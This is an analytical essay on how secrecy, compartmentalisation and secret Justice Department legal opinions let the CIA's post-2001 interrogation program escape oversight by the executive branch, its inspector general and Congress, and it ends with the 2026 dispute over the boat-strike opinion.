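The dispute over effectiveness has little bearing on whether the CIA broke the norm, because the Convention makes no exception for torture that works. It matters more for understanding how the program won approval. Officials elsewhere in government accepted the techniques because the CIA told them that lives depended on their use, and because the program was secret, few people could test that claim. The agency's own reviewers relied heavily on the program's staff. King concludes that policymakers based their decisions on anecdotes.

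The dispute most relevant to secrecy is whether the CIA deliberately misled the officials and legislators who were supposed to supervise it. The CIA denies this and admits only a limited number of inaccurate or imprecise statements. Preston went further and told the Senate that the agency's briefings to the committee had included inaccurate information and that its efforts "fell well short" of the standards it had since adopted.

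The CIA acknowledges in its response that secrecy led it to keep some prisoners longer than it should have. They had seen a secret site and knew that the program existed, and releasing them or handing them to someone else could have exposed both.

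## How did the program avoid checks inside the executive branch?

A program hidden from the public can still be checked by others in the executive branch. A president and his cabinet can forbid it, other departments can object, an inspector general can investigate, and the program's own staff can protest or refuse. Many of these people hold the highest clearances. To stop them from interfering, somebody has to leave them out of the compartment or ignore those who are in it.

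Jimenez Bacardi (2015), in *Speaking Law to War*, argues that a government's treatment of wartime prisoners depends on how deeply its security offices have built international law into their approvals, training and legal advice. He studies six American offices: the White House Counsel, the National Security Council (NSC), the OLC, the State and Defense Departments, and the CIA. Officials for and against restraint compete at four stages: within an agency, between agencies, in the field and in later review. By his measure, American legal routines were too weak to end torture at any time in the Vietnam War. After 2001 they were too weak to prevent the CIA program but strong enough to reverse it.

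Officials can compete in this way only if they know what is going on. For more than a year after the program began, the secretaries of state and defense received no briefing on its specifics.

### When the overseers learned

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence used CIA records to work out when the main overseers learned of the program or first set rules for it.

| Overseer | Date | How far the program had gone |
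|---|---|---|
| CIA inspector general, first briefing | After Gul Rahman's death in November 2002 | At least 22 prisoners held at two sites, one of them dead |
| CIA director, first formal guidelines | January 2003 | 40 of the 119 known prisoners already in custody or through it |
| Secretaries of state and defense, first briefing on specifics | September 2003 | 13 months after the Justice Department approved the techniques, six months after the last waterboarding |
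| President, first CIA briefing on specific techniques, according to CIA records | April 2006 | 38 of the 39 prisoners known to have undergone the techniques had already done so |

CIA director George Tenet knew of the program from the start, though he did not issue formal rules until January 2003. But CIA leaders and senior lawyers told the inspector general in 2003 that they knew little or nothing about operations at COBALT, and some believed nobody used the techniques there. Classification cannot explain this, since they ran the agency. In its response, the CIA says managers closely watched the treatment of famous prisoners but neglected the others.

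Several senior officials outside the CIA also knew about the program early. The agency says it consulted the vice president, the national security adviser, White House lawyers and the attorney general.

Accounts differ on what President George W. Bush knew about the techniques. Tenet and his successor, Porter Goss, told the inspector general that they had not briefed him on them. According to CIA records, when officers briefed him in April 2006, he was uncomfortable with the image of a prisoner in a diaper, chained to the ceiling. But Bush wrote in his memoir that he discussed the techniques with Tenet in 2002 and personally approved them before the CIA used them on Abu Zubaydah. John Rizzo, the CIA lawyer, disputes this in his own memoir. The CIA concedes that its records on the subject are incomplete.

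Neither man had an obvious motive to give the account he did. Tenet would have been safer with the president's approval behind him, and Bush took on responsibility by claiming to have given it. But Tenet may have been shielding the president, and Bush the officers who acted in his name. A conversation in general terms in 2002 would fit both Bush's memoir and his discomfort four years later. If Bush did approve the techniques, secrecy does not explain why he didn't stop them.

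### Leaving out the likely objectors

In mid-2003 the president issued a statement for a United Nations day in support of torture victims, and the White House said publicly that the United States treated its prisoners humanely. CIA officials wondered whether they still had political support and asked the White House to reauthorize the program. In late July they warned selected members of the National Security Council that ending the program would "result in loss of life, possibly extensive", and they got the reauthorization.

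Colin Powell, the secretary of state, had still not been briefed. On 31 July Rizzo emailed that the White House was "extremely concerned" that Powell "would blow his stack" if he learned what had been going on. Rizzo was relaying other people's worries, but the worry he described was that Powell would object. He didn't mention leaks, the usual reason for limiting access to a secret. Richard Armitage, Powell's deputy, later complained that he and Powell had been "cut out" of the NSC's coordination.

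The CIA replies that the White House decided who needed to know and that the agency could not brief anyone on its own authority. It adds that it "undoubtedly was comfortable" with the restrictions. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accepts that the White House ordered the delay in briefing the two secretaries. That is somewhat at odds with the committee's finding that the CIA impeded White House oversight, because in Powell's case the White House weakened its own oversight. The committee's Republican minority also contests the finding. Stronger evidence for it is that CIA officers also failed to answer some White House officials' questions truthfully or fully.

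It is hard to know whether Powell would have stopped the program. It continued after he was briefed in September 2003. Perhaps the White House had overestimated the risk that he would stop it, or perhaps his objections came too late, after his colleagues had reauthorized it. Other officials resisted when they learned enough. In 2004 a Defense Department official told the CIA that the government "should not be in the position of causing people to disappear", and the department refused to take the CIA's prisoners.

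Federal law requires the government to keep each American ambassador fully informed of its activities in the country where they serve. In two countries, the CIA told the ambassador about a planned prison only after it had made a deal with the host government. In two others, where it never opened a site, it asked local officials not to tell the ambassador. CIA officers also told ambassadors not to discuss the program with the State Department, so they could not ask their superiors for guidance. The CIA disputes part of this, saying that ambassadors in host countries knew of the sites and that its station chiefs gave them a secure channel to Washington.

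Such restrictions could lead to episodes like one in June 2004, when Powell ordered an ambassador to deliver a formal protest to a foreign government that was secretly holding some of its detainees for the CIA. The protest demanded that the government give the Red Cross access to all the detainees it held.

### The FBI's withdrawal

The FBI had a stricter practice than the CIA. UC Davis' *The Interrogation of Abu Zubaydah* reproduces a message from one of the FBI agents who first questioned Abu Zubaydah. The agent described holding his hand through medical procedures and building a rapport with him, and complained that the FBI team was now "written out" of future interviews. On 13 April 2002, while Abu Zubaydah was still in hospital, the CIA began its own interrogation plan with an 11-minute meeting.

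FBI leaders then decided that their staff would take no part in coercive questioning at secret sites. The CIA stresses that this was the bureau's choice and that its agents had already joined a round-the-clock effort to keep Abu Zubaydah from sleeping. But the CIA also admits it had "significant concerns" about the FBI's presence, because agents might later have to disclose the program and its locations in court. The FBI gathers evidence for trials, which were among the few places where an interrogator might have had to describe these methods under oath.

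The FBI's refusal kept its agents out of later abuse, but it also meant that the people most likely to object were not in the interrogation rooms. FBI Director Robert Mueller asked for access to CIA prisoners when he thought the bureau needed it to understand threats inside the United States. The CIA turned down specific requests. It did send the FBI thousands of intelligence reports on what prisoners had said, but these did not describe what interrogators had done to them.

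### Objections from the staff

People inside the program objected too. Interrogators who had worked on 'Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri thought he was cooperating and opposed using the techniques on him again. Headquarters disagreed and sent an untrained interrogator, who threatened al-Nashiri with a gun and a drill. When a contractor recommended going further, the chief interrogator threatened to quit, fearing that this might push al-Nashiri "over the edge psychologically". In other cases, psychologists recommended less isolation, and medical staff questioned whether the techniques were safe. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that managers regularly overrode such concerns.

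CIA managers discouraged officers from putting legal doubts in writing. In 2002, officers in the field questioned whether long waterboarding sessions were useful or legal. Jose Rodriguez, who headed the agency's Counterterrorism Center, urged them to keep "speculative language as to the legality of given activities" out of cables and emails. Such language "is not helpful", he wrote in the message, which was printed in Mother Jones' *Quote of the Day* (2014).

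The CIA says Rodriguez was only reminding officers to leave legal judgments to lawyers. That would explain telling them not to rule on the law, but not telling them to keep doubts out of writing, where an investigator or a lawyer in another office might later find them. The lawyers closest to the program worked in Rodriguez's own center. According to a CIA summary of Abu Zubaydah's interrogation, they reviewed and approved specific techniques in advance, case by case. An officer who took a doubt to them was therefore asking them to reconsider their own advice.

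Less formal records were easy to lose. The CIA told the Senate committee that it could not produce all the requested emails because of its retention policies. The Federation of American Scientists' *CIA Torture Report* notes that investigators sometimes recovered a missing message only because someone had replied to it.

The CIA denies that it silenced anyone and describes a "vibrant internal debate". Some evidence supports this. Officers sent nine pages of comments and corrections on a draft of the president's 2006 speech about the program, and complaints from employees prompted many of the inspector general's investigations. Not every dissenter wanted more restraint. One officer said he felt "ostracized" for believing that prisoners had held information back, in an exchange where he and a colleague mainly regretted the loss of the coercive techniques.

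### Judging their own results

The two contract psychologists who designed the techniques also assessed whether prisoners were fit to undergo more of them, including prisoners they had interrogated themselves. In early 2003 headquarters ruled that no contractor could write the official psychological assessment. But the pair formed a company in 2005, and the CIA acknowledges that under the company's contract they were to evaluate how well their own methods worked. The contract would have been worth more than $180 million if the CIA had exercised every option. By 2008 contractors made up 85 percent of the workforce in the CIA's detention and interrogation unit.

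Attempts at an independent assessment did not establish whether the techniques worked. In 2004 two senior officers from outside the Counterterrorism Center reviewed the program, relying on briefings from the people who ran it. They called it a "success" without saying whether the techniques worked, and said that testing this would break federal rules on human experimentation. The following year the CIA asked two people from outside the agency to assess the program. One admitted that he lacked the expertise to judge the techniques but called the program a "great success", and the other concluded that there was "no objective way" to tell whether they worked.

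The officers were right that they could not ethically run an experiment, but they could have checked the files, as Senate staff later did. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no sign that any of these reviewers had confirmed even that the intelligence the CIA cited came during or after the use of the techniques.

### The 2004 Special Review

The CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, came closest to checking the program from within. He had signed the CIA's 1989 letter to the Senate against inhumane techniques. His office had no part in running the program, and the law required him to tell Congress if the agency denied him information.

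Helgerson learned of the program late, from the people in charge of it. James Pavitt, the deputy director for operations, reported Rahman's death to Helgerson's office and in January 2003 asked it to investigate the treatment of al-Nashiri. The office separately heard that some employees feared human rights violations at an overseas site, according to a document posted by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

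The CIA Office of the Inspector General's *Special Review* of 7 May 2004 described mock executions, threats with a handgun and a power drill, smoke used to make prisoners vomit, and excessive waterboarding. It also covered the death of a detainee after four days of detention and brutal interrogation. Investigators concluded that the effectiveness of particular techniques was not easy to measure. They also thought judgments about prisoners relied too heavily on "presumptions of what the individual might or should know".

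The review led the CIA to suspend the techniques that same month and ask the Justice Department to confirm that they were legal. But officials made exceptions, approving the techniques case by case for five prisoners between then and December 2005. In May 2005 the Justice Department declared 13 techniques lawful. Helgerson could recommend that the CIA seek a new legal opinion, but he had no control over its conclusions.

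CIA leaders had already attacked Helgerson's draft. Pavitt wrote that it should have concluded that "our efforts have thwarted attacks and saved lives". Scott Muller, the agency's general counsel, called it "imbalanced and inaccurate". The final text did contain inaccuracies, but some favored the program, because CIA officers had given Helgerson's staff wrong information about what the interrogations had achieved. The CIA admits to two such errors that it did not correct at the time.

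On 17 May 2004, the inspector general's office also sent a copy of the review to Brent Scowcroft, who had requested it as chairman of the president's Intelligence Oversight Board, a body outside the agency (CIA, 2004). Scowcroft then asked for the source documents. In *Letter re Report of Special Review*, Helgerson enclosed 34 pages but told him to request the documents written by CIA lawyers from the agency's general counsel, who had attacked the draft review.

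Two CIA directors later put pressure on Helgerson's office. On 21 July 2005 Goss asked him in writing to start no new reviews of the Counterterrorism Center until he had finished those underway, because their combined burden was affecting the center's work. Helgerson refused four days later, and the CIA says that he did not cut back. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the next director, had an adviser, Robert Dietz, examine the inspector general's office. The Senate committee calls this unprecedented. The CIA says that Dietz was to settle whether officers should take legal guidance from the inspector general or the general counsel, and later to look into complaints of bias.

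Helgerson accepted more than a dozen of Dietz's recommendations. Some would improve any investigation, such as recording interviews and letting people rebut errors of fact. But an inspector general who knows his director may investigate him has reason to be careful about what he investigates next, even if he stands firm the first time.

### Discipline

An inspector general can report misconduct, but managers decide what to do about it. The CIA wrongly detained Khalid al-Masri, a German citizen, in 2004, and took no action against the officer its inspector general had faulted. It told Congress that the director believed "mistakes should be expected in a business filled with uncertainty" and preferred officers who saw too many connections between suspects to officers who saw too few.

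The CIA defends its record by citing six accountability proceedings it held from 2003 to 2012, which examined 30 people and sanctioned 16, including some of the lawyers whose advice had led to al-Masri's detention. It also cites nearly 60 investigations by the inspector general, more than 50 of which ended without findings that called for an accountability review. One of the others led to a criminal conviction.

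These numbers are hard to interpret. An investigator may fail to confirm a complaint because it is false or because nobody kept proper records, as happened at COBALT. More important, the agency concedes that none of the accountability proceedings held the program's senior managers responsible.

### The destruction of the videotapes

The tapes of Abu Zubaydah and al-Nashiri were the only record of the interrogations that did not depend on what an officer chose to write. CIA lawyers finished reviewing them on 9 January 2003, according to emptywheel's blog post on the agency's released files, *The Abu Zubaydah Document*. The lawyers concluded that the officers' cables described the interrogations accurately.

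In November 2005 a CIA station used that judgment to justify destroying the tapes. Its cable, *Request Approval to Destroy Video Tapes* (2005), also noted that the inspector general no longer needed them for his investigation. Rodriguez, by then head of the CIA's clandestine service, approved the request. Human Rights First's *Senate Report on CIA Torture* notes that the White House counsel and the director of national intelligence had both objected to destroying the tapes.

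Both stated reasons were weak. The cables could not replace the tapes because they left out at least one serious incident on the waterboard. Investigators other than the inspector general might also want to see the tapes. Senator Carl Levin had recently proposed an independent commission on the treatment of detainees, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that his proposal had prompted renewed calls inside the CIA to destroy the tapes.

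The tapes were already classified, so officials would have had little reason to destroy them if they had trusted classification to keep them hidden. The timing suggests that they expected outsiders to demand the tapes and thought they might have to hand them over.

### What classification added

An agency that did no classified work could have done most of these things, including destroying the tapes. Managers in ordinary organizations also defend their projects against auditors, go easy on staff who meant well, and let the people in charge report on their own success. The CIA's lawyers were trying to protect its officers before the interrogation techniques had been approved. In July 2002, according to the ACLU's *Exhibit H* (2017), lawyers in the Counterterrorism Center drafted a letter asking the attorney general to promise "in advance" not to prosecute Abu Zubaydah's interrogators.

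Without compartment rules, the White House would have had more trouble keeping Secretary of State Colin Powell uninformed. It could have met without him, but he would normally have heard about the subject from his staff, his ambassadors or the newspapers. The rules closed off the first two sources and made it a breach of duty for anyone in the program to tell him. They also gave officials a respectable reason to exclude a colleague, since they could say he had no need to know.

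Classification also limited what an objector could achieve. The FBI's leaders could withdraw their agents but could not say publicly why. Helgerson's findings went to a small group of cleared readers, many of whom had approved or run the program. The American Civil Liberties Union received a copy through a freedom of information request in August 2009, more than five years after he finished, and published it as *CIA Office of Inspector General's May 2004 Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2009). The government had blacked out details of the psychologists' role as interrogators in that copy. Those details appeared only in the version of the CIA Office of the Inspector General's report released in September 2016.

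The CIA argues that the Senate committee's account is implausible because it would require a "years-long conspiracy" among leaders at all levels, with help from many analysts and other officers. This is a fair objection to the claim that the whole agency set out to deceive. But other departments can be kept uninformed without a conspiracy when the rules already forbid people to talk. A station chief who told an ambassador to stay silent, or an analyst who did not mention the program to a friend at the State Department, could believe he was protecting a secret. The false statements are harder to explain, because need-to-know rules allow an officer to withhold an answer but do not require him to give a false one.

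## How did secret legal opinions permit what the law prohibited?

From 2002 to 2007, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) repeatedly told the CIA that its interrogation methods did not break the law against torture. When a CIA officer doubted that a technique was legal, his managers could reply that the Justice Department had approved it, and he had little to say in response. Prosecutors could also hardly charge someone for doing what their own department had told him was lawful.

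### The two opinions of 1 August 2002

John Yoo, a deputy in the office, did most of the drafting, and Jay Bybee, who headed it, signed both opinions. In the first, addressed to the White House counsel, Bybee interpreted the torture statute in general terms. He wrote that physical pain qualified as torture only if it matched the pain of "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death", and that mental harm had to last for months or years.

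Lawyers have to set a threshold for "severe" pain, because the word is vague and, as Jimenez Bacardi notes, courts keep revising what counts as torture. But Bybee took his threshold from federal laws on health benefits, which list severe pain among the symptoms of a medical emergency. Those laws do not define how much pain is severe, and people can suffer terribly without organ damage.

Bybee also argued that an interrogator commits torture only if severe pain is his precise objective, so one who merely knew that his methods would cause such pain might be innocent. The usual objection is that an interrogator who hurts a man to make him talk intends the pain as a means to that end. The Convention against Torture lists obtaining information as its first example of a torturer's purpose.

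The rest of the opinion offered legal defenses for interrogators whose conduct was torture even under this definition. Bybee claimed that Congress could not restrict interrogations the president ordered as commander in chief. He didn't cite *Youngstown* (1952), the leading Supreme Court decision against a president who claimed such power in wartime. He added that an accused interrogator might plead necessity, arguing that he broke the law to prevent a greater harm. CIA lawyers were already considering that defense in November 2001.

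The Convention Against Torture allows no exceptional circumstances to justify torture. Bybee argued that Congress knew of this clause and left it out of the statute, so it must have meant to keep the necessity defense available. This argument is weak because Congress passed the statute to carry out the Convention. The Supreme Court had also questioned in 2001 whether federal courts had authority to recognize a necessity defense that Congress had not enacted.

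The head of the Criminal Division had refused to promise the CIA in advance that he would not prosecute. The department's ethics investigators later thought it likely that Yoo then added these sections on defenses to give the agency much the same protection.

In the second opinion, addressed to the CIA, Bybee applied the narrow definition to ten techniques the agency wanted to use on Abu Zubaydah and approved them all. He accepted that waterboarding would make a prisoner feel he was about to die, which the statute treats as a possible source of severe mental pain. But he concluded that it was not torture because he expected no lasting mental harm. His main evidence was that American military trainees had undergone the procedure without such harm. Critics object that trainees know the exercise will soon end and their instructors will not kill them.

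### What the CIA told the lawyers about waterboarding

Bybee limited his approval to the facts the CIA had given him and warned that it might not apply if those facts changed. The CIA inspector general's 2004 review and the Senate study later let readers compare what the CIA had told him with what interrogators did.

| What the CIA told the OLC in 2002 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Military trainers used the same procedure safely | Interrogators poured much larger volumes of water, and CIA medical staff considered the training experience almost irrelevant |
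| Repetition would not be substantial | Interrogators applied water at least 83 times to Abu Zubaydah and 183 times to Khalid Sheikh Mohammed |
| The procedure caused no actual physical harm | It caused convulsions and vomiting, and CIA records describe Mohammed's sessions as a "series of near drownings" |

The CIA had also misinformed the OLC about the prisoner. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the agency overstated Abu Zubaydah's rank in al-Qaeda and said interrogators were certain he was withholding plans for attacks. It then told staff that interrogation took "precedence" over his medical care, contrary to what it had told the Justice Department, and his bullet wound got worse.

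The OLC applied the law to the CIA's description of its own program without independently checking that description. When CIA officials found that they had given the Justice Department wrong information, they rarely corrected it. The government nevertheless cited the OLC's approval as an independent judgment that the program was legal. In September 2006, President Bush told the public that the department had reviewed the CIA's methods extensively and found them lawful. A listener would reasonably have assumed that somebody outside the agency had examined what interrogators were doing.

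Deception only partly explains why the OLC's approval remained in place. According to the inspector general's review, Attorney General John Ashcroft learned at a July 2003 meeting that interrogators had waterboarded one man 119 times. By the CIA general counsel's account, Ashcroft replied that the agency was well within the OLC's opinion. If that account is right, he knew that one of the assumptions behind the approval was false and let the approval stand.

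### Withdrawal in public

The first opinion stayed secret for 22 months, until the Washington Post obtained it in June 2004, weeks after photographs appeared of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The Justice Department disavowed it two weeks later. Harold Koh, by then dean of Yale Law School, told the Senate that it was perhaps the most clearly mistaken legal opinion he had ever read.

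The leak was only one reason Goldsmith withdrew the 2002 opinion. He had taken over the OLC in October 2003 and had already concluded that the opinion was badly flawed. He had also told the Defense Department to stop relying on a similar one that Yoo wrote for the military in March 2003. So a new lawyer with access to secret opinions could correct them from inside the government, but Goldsmith had not yet withdrawn the 2002 opinion when it leaked.

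Daniel Levin, Goldsmith's acting successor, published a replacement opinion on 30 December 2004. He dropped the comparison with organ failure, rejected the idea that a good motive excuses torture, and left out the claims about presidential power and necessity, which he thought he did not need to address. In a footnote, he wrote that he had reviewed the office's earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and believed that none of their conclusions would change under his standard, even though his opinion reads like a return to the ordinary meaning of the law.

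Outsiders could not tell how much that footnote covered, because the second opinion of August 2002 stayed secret until April 2009. The public could read the government's new definition of torture without knowing that the government thought waterboarding fell outside it.

### The opinions of 2005 and 2007

Steven Bradbury, the next acting head of the OLC, signed two opinions on 10 May 2005. He approved 13 techniques individually in one and their combined use in the other. Four were new to the approved list: nudity, dietary manipulation, abdominal slaps and dousing with cold water. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the CIA had used all four before mid-2004 without the Justice Department's approval.

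By then Bradbury had read the inspector general's criticism of the waterboarding. In response, he set limits, such as a maximum of two sessions a day, but still found the technique lawful. The standard objection to both opinions is that they treated a question about suffering as one about how much of each technique to use. James Comey, the deputy attorney general, accepted the first opinion but fought the second because he thought the techniques' combined effects needed far more scrutiny. In emails that were later released, he described warning the attorney general how the opinion would look when it became public.

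On 30 May Bradbury took up the Convention's separate ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. He argued that it did not apply to CIA prisons abroad, and that even if it did, American law forbade only treatment that "shocks the conscience", which treatment that protected the country from attack did not. Levin had left out necessity as an excuse for breaking the law, but Bradbury now used it to argue that the treatment was legal.

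This made the CIA's claims of success part of the legal test. In March the agency had sent the department examples of what the techniques had achieved, and Bradbury relied on them in concluding that the program produced "substantial quantities of otherwise unavailable intelligence". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later found the examples inaccurate.

Philip Zelikow, a senior State Department official, made the best-known internal objection. He argued in a February 2006 memorandum that American courts would never accept such treatment in an ordinary prison, and that Bradbury's reasoning could in principle permit it there. The White House tried to collect and destroy every copy of the memorandum, according to Zelikow, but one survived in State Department files.

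By July 2007 Congress had banned cruel treatment of prisoners held anywhere, and the Supreme Court had ruled that minimum protections in the Geneva Conventions applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda. Bradbury still approved six techniques, including long sleep deprivation. He reasoned that the techniques were neither cruel nor an outrage on personal dignity, given the safeguards and the threat they were meant to avert. He relied on the same claims of effectiveness, so the same objection applies. The CIA had also inaccurately described senators' views of the program to the Justice Department.

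### Who could have answered

Very few lawyers saw the 2002 opinions before Bybee signed them. One of them, Patrick Philbin, told Yoo that the section on presidential power was unnecessary, but Yoo kept it. The OLC did not consult the State Department's lawyers, who normally advise the government on treaties.

Senior military lawyers saw similar reasoning in early 2003, when a Pentagon working group on interrogation received Yoo's draft for the armed forces, and they objected in writing within weeks. Jack Rives, the Air Force's deputy judge advocate general, warned that some of the proposed techniques looked like crimes under both American and military law. But by then the CIA had been using its techniques for half a year, and the military lawyers had no power to overrule the OLC.

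Their experience suggests that wider consultation would have quickly exposed the opinions' weaknesses, though it might not have changed the result. The program's defenders needed agreement from only one office, whose view was binding. Judges and scholars could have made a bad opinion harder to defend politically, as they did in 2004, but only if they were able to read it.

### The ethics review

The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, spent about five years reviewing the 2002 opinions. In July 2009 it concluded that Yoo had intentionally failed in his duty to give independent and candid advice, and that Bybee had recklessly disregarded the same duty. It wanted to refer both men to their state bars, which can suspend or disbar a lawyer.

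David Margolis, a career official with the final say, overruled the finding of misconduct in January 2010. He criticized the investigators for changing their standard between drafts and for failing to show that the two men had broken a clear, known rule. He also gave weight to the fear in 2002 of further attacks. He found that the two men had shown poor judgment, which does not lead to a bar referral, and said his decision did not endorse their work.

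Margolis had a point that a profession should say in advance what kind of advice it will punish. But he did not find the lawyers' reasoning sound, and his ruling left a gap in accountability because interrogators could say they had relied on the lawyers, and the lawyers could say they had sincerely believed what they wrote.

Secrecy also protected Bybee during his confirmation as a federal appeals judge. The Senate confirmed him in March 2003, fifteen months before most senators could have known about the opinion.

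### Why officials wanted it in writing

Governments that torture have more often denied it than asked lawyers to approve it. In *The lawyers' war*, Stampnitzky (2016) argues that the Bush administration deliberately chose legal justification and a degree of openness because human rights law, and the risk of prosecution it brought, had made denial harder to sustain. Her argument is an important qualification to accounts based on secrecy alone. But her evidence comes from published memoirs, and officials writing after exposure had reason to present openness as their plan. The legal opinions were initially secret, and they look more like insurance in case of exposure than part of a plan for openness.

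In a 2015 article based on her study of the National Security Agency, the law professor Margo Schlanger argues that when lawyers and legal rules dominate oversight, officials ask whether something is legal and neglect whether they should do it. She calls this habit "intelligence legalism." The CIA followed this pattern when it responded to its inspector general's 2004 review by asking the Justice Department for another legal opinion.

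Schlanger's idea explains why a favorable opinion could end an argument, but not why the opinion was favorable. Most lawyers read the law as already forbidding these methods, so an agency that asked only whether they were legal should still have been told no.

### Secret law and confidential advice

Secret law is a binding legal interpretation that the public, and often the legislature, cannot read. The 2002 opinions fit this definition closely, because anyone could read the torture statute, but the officials bound by it followed the opinions' secret interpretation, which set a different rule.

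Governments have serious reasons to keep legal advice confidential. An official who can consult a lawyer in private is more likely to ask before acting and to describe an embarrassing plan honestly. A lawyer who expects publication may write to defend the government instead of warning it. Some opinions also contain details of operations that an enemy could exploit. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* (2026) rests partly on similar reasoning, that presidents need advice from many people to make hard decisions and that the privilege keeps those exchanges confidential.

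This defense works best for plans that a lawyer rejects or an official abandons, and is much weaker once an agency adopts the opinion as its rule. American courts recognize this difference through the "working law" doctrine, which bars an agency from using the privileges for legal advice and internal deliberation to hide law that it is applying. The government can still withhold properly classified facts, but Levin's 2004 opinion shows that it can publish a legal standard without describing any operation. The opinion also shows that readers learn little from a published standard if its application stays secret.

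### The boat-strike opinion

A dispute over these principles began in 2025, when the US military started killing people on boats it suspected of carrying drugs. *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), written by the federal judge hearing the case, sets out the sequence of events. President Trump authorized force against certain criminal groups on 25 July. On 5 August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered lethal strikes, reportedly without requiring the military to identify anyone aboard. The first strike came on 2 September, and the OLC issued its classified opinion three days later. The administration had requested an opinion in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes*, so lawyers may have informally approved the strikes before they began.

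The strikes had killed 234 people by 30 September 2026, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026). The OLC reportedly argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which would make the killings lawful acts of war. The opinion also declares the personnel involved immune from prosecution, according to The Intercept (2025). The Center for Constitutional Rights, which is suing for the opinion's release, gives the main objection in *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo Trump Administration Claims Justifies its Illegal* (2026). An armed conflict with a private group requires an organized armed force engaged in prolonged violence against the state, and the center says no cartel meets that test.

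The secrecy is less complete than in 2002. Trump announced the first strike himself, and members of Congress have read the opinion. More lawyers also worked on the opinion. The ACLU's *FOIA Request for OLC Memo and July 2025 Directive Concerning Lethal Strikes* quotes a nominee for Army general counsel as saying it came from an "interagency lawyers working group".

Even so, the opinion seems to have quieted dissent. In a CNN report carried by the television station KION, military lawyers said the strikes did not appear lawful. They added that they could not overrule the OLC and that colleagues were reluctant to object openly. Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield* explains that the opinion removes the dilemma for an officer who must obey orders but must refuse a patently illegal one. The opinion can have this effect whether or not the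 public knows about the strikes.

In September 2026 Judge Engelmayer ruled that the Defense Department had adopted the opinion as working law, so the government could not withhold it as internal deliberation or lawyer's advice. He did not decide whether a stronger privilege, for communications with the president, protected it. The government may lose that privilege if it shares a document beyond the president's close advisers. The department's general counsel had sworn that only people with security clearance and a need to know had seen the department's copy. But the judge observed, in a passage quoted in ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026), that needing to know the limits of his authority does not make a commander a presidential adviser.

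The government refused to identify the opinion's readers, even to the judge, arguing that sharing it within the executive branch could never waive the privilege. On 27 October the judge called its arguments baseless and gave it fourteen days to tell him in confidence who had read the opinion, when and why, according to ABC Color's *Un juez de EE.UU. exige aclarar quién accedió al informe que justifica* (2026). The latest account, CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*, reports that he was still weighing the claim. The department had meanwhile invoked the same privilege for its opinion on Trump's acceptance of a jet from Qatar.

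The boat-strike opinion remains secret, though the government's lawyer conceded in June 2026 that parts of its legal analysis could be released without revealing classified information. The administration can release such opinions when it chooses. In January it published a redacted opinion on the military operation that captured Venezuela's president, as *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (Pompilio, 2026) reported.

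Senators could also use a judicial nomination to obtain the text, because Trump has nominated T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the OLC, as a federal judge. According to Talking Points Memo's *Why This Trump Lame-Duck Judicial Nomination Could be a Self-Own for the*, senators did this in 2014, when they used the nomination of David Barron, a former acting head of the office, to extract his secret opinion on killing an American citizen by drone in Yemen. A Republican senator blocked a committee vote on Gaiser in November 2026. But according to Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama Signed Off on Deadly*, his stated objections were that Gaiser is not from Texas and has little trial experience.

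## Why did Congress, the courts and other states not stop it?

When the Senate confirmed Jay Bybee as a judge in March 2003, senators could bargain for the secret legal opinion on interrogation only if they knew it existed. The CIA had told only a handful of members of Congress about its interrogation techniques, and those members were not free to tell the others. The prisoners had the strongest reason to challenge the program, but they were held in secret and could not reach a court. Several foreign governments knew about the prisons because they had agreed to host them.

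### What Congress heard, and when

The CIA first briefed the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee on the techniques in September 2002, after interrogators had used them on Abu Zubaydah. Congress was in recess for most of August, which may explain a few weeks of the delay. But when Bob Graham, the Democrat who chaired the committee, asked for more information, he got none. CIA officials waited for him to leave the committee, which they knew he would do in January 2003. The Center for Public Integrity (2014) quotes an internal email in which the agency's liaison to Congress wrote of wanting to "get off the hook on the cheap".

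Graham had also wanted the committee to assess the interrogations itself. According to a CIA memorandum on a February 2003 briefing, his Republican successor, Pat Roberts, saw no reason to pursue the idea. Secrecy therefore explains only part of the committee's inaction, since one of the few senators who could have pressed the CIA apparently chose not to.

John Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman from 2003, tried to investigate. The CIA resisted, and in 2006 it refused to give requested documents to the full committee. It also declined to answer other members' questions about interrogation until 6 September 2006, the day President Bush announced the program. By then, 117 of the 119 known prisoners had entered CIA custody. The CIA says the White House dictated the restriction.

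The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the CIA was giving classified information about the program to selected journalists before it briefed the full committee. In 2005, the deputy director of the Counterterrorism Center wrote to a colleague, "We either get out and sell, or we get hammered". He explained that Congress reads the press and might cut the agency's authorities and budget. Since officials were sharing the secret with reporters, it is hard to believe that protecting it required withholding it from senators with security clearances.

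The full briefings were unreliable too. The committee later counted roughly three dozen inaccurate statements in CIA director Michael Hayden's April 2007 testimony. For example, he testified that he knew of no CIA staff who had expressed concerns, but CIA records described some as moved to "tears and choking up" after seeing a waterboarding. The CIA concedes that his testimony contained "some inaccuracies" and says it should have prepared him better, but denies any intent to mislead.

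### What a briefed leader could do

Suppose a committee chairman left the September 2002 briefing convinced that the CIA was torturing people. He could not ask the committee's lawyers to research the torture statute, because they were not cleared to know about the program. At most, a senior aide had attended the briefing with him. He had no CIA documents to study and could not openly keep notes. CIA officers told him that the Justice Department had approved the techniques, but he did not have its legal opinions.

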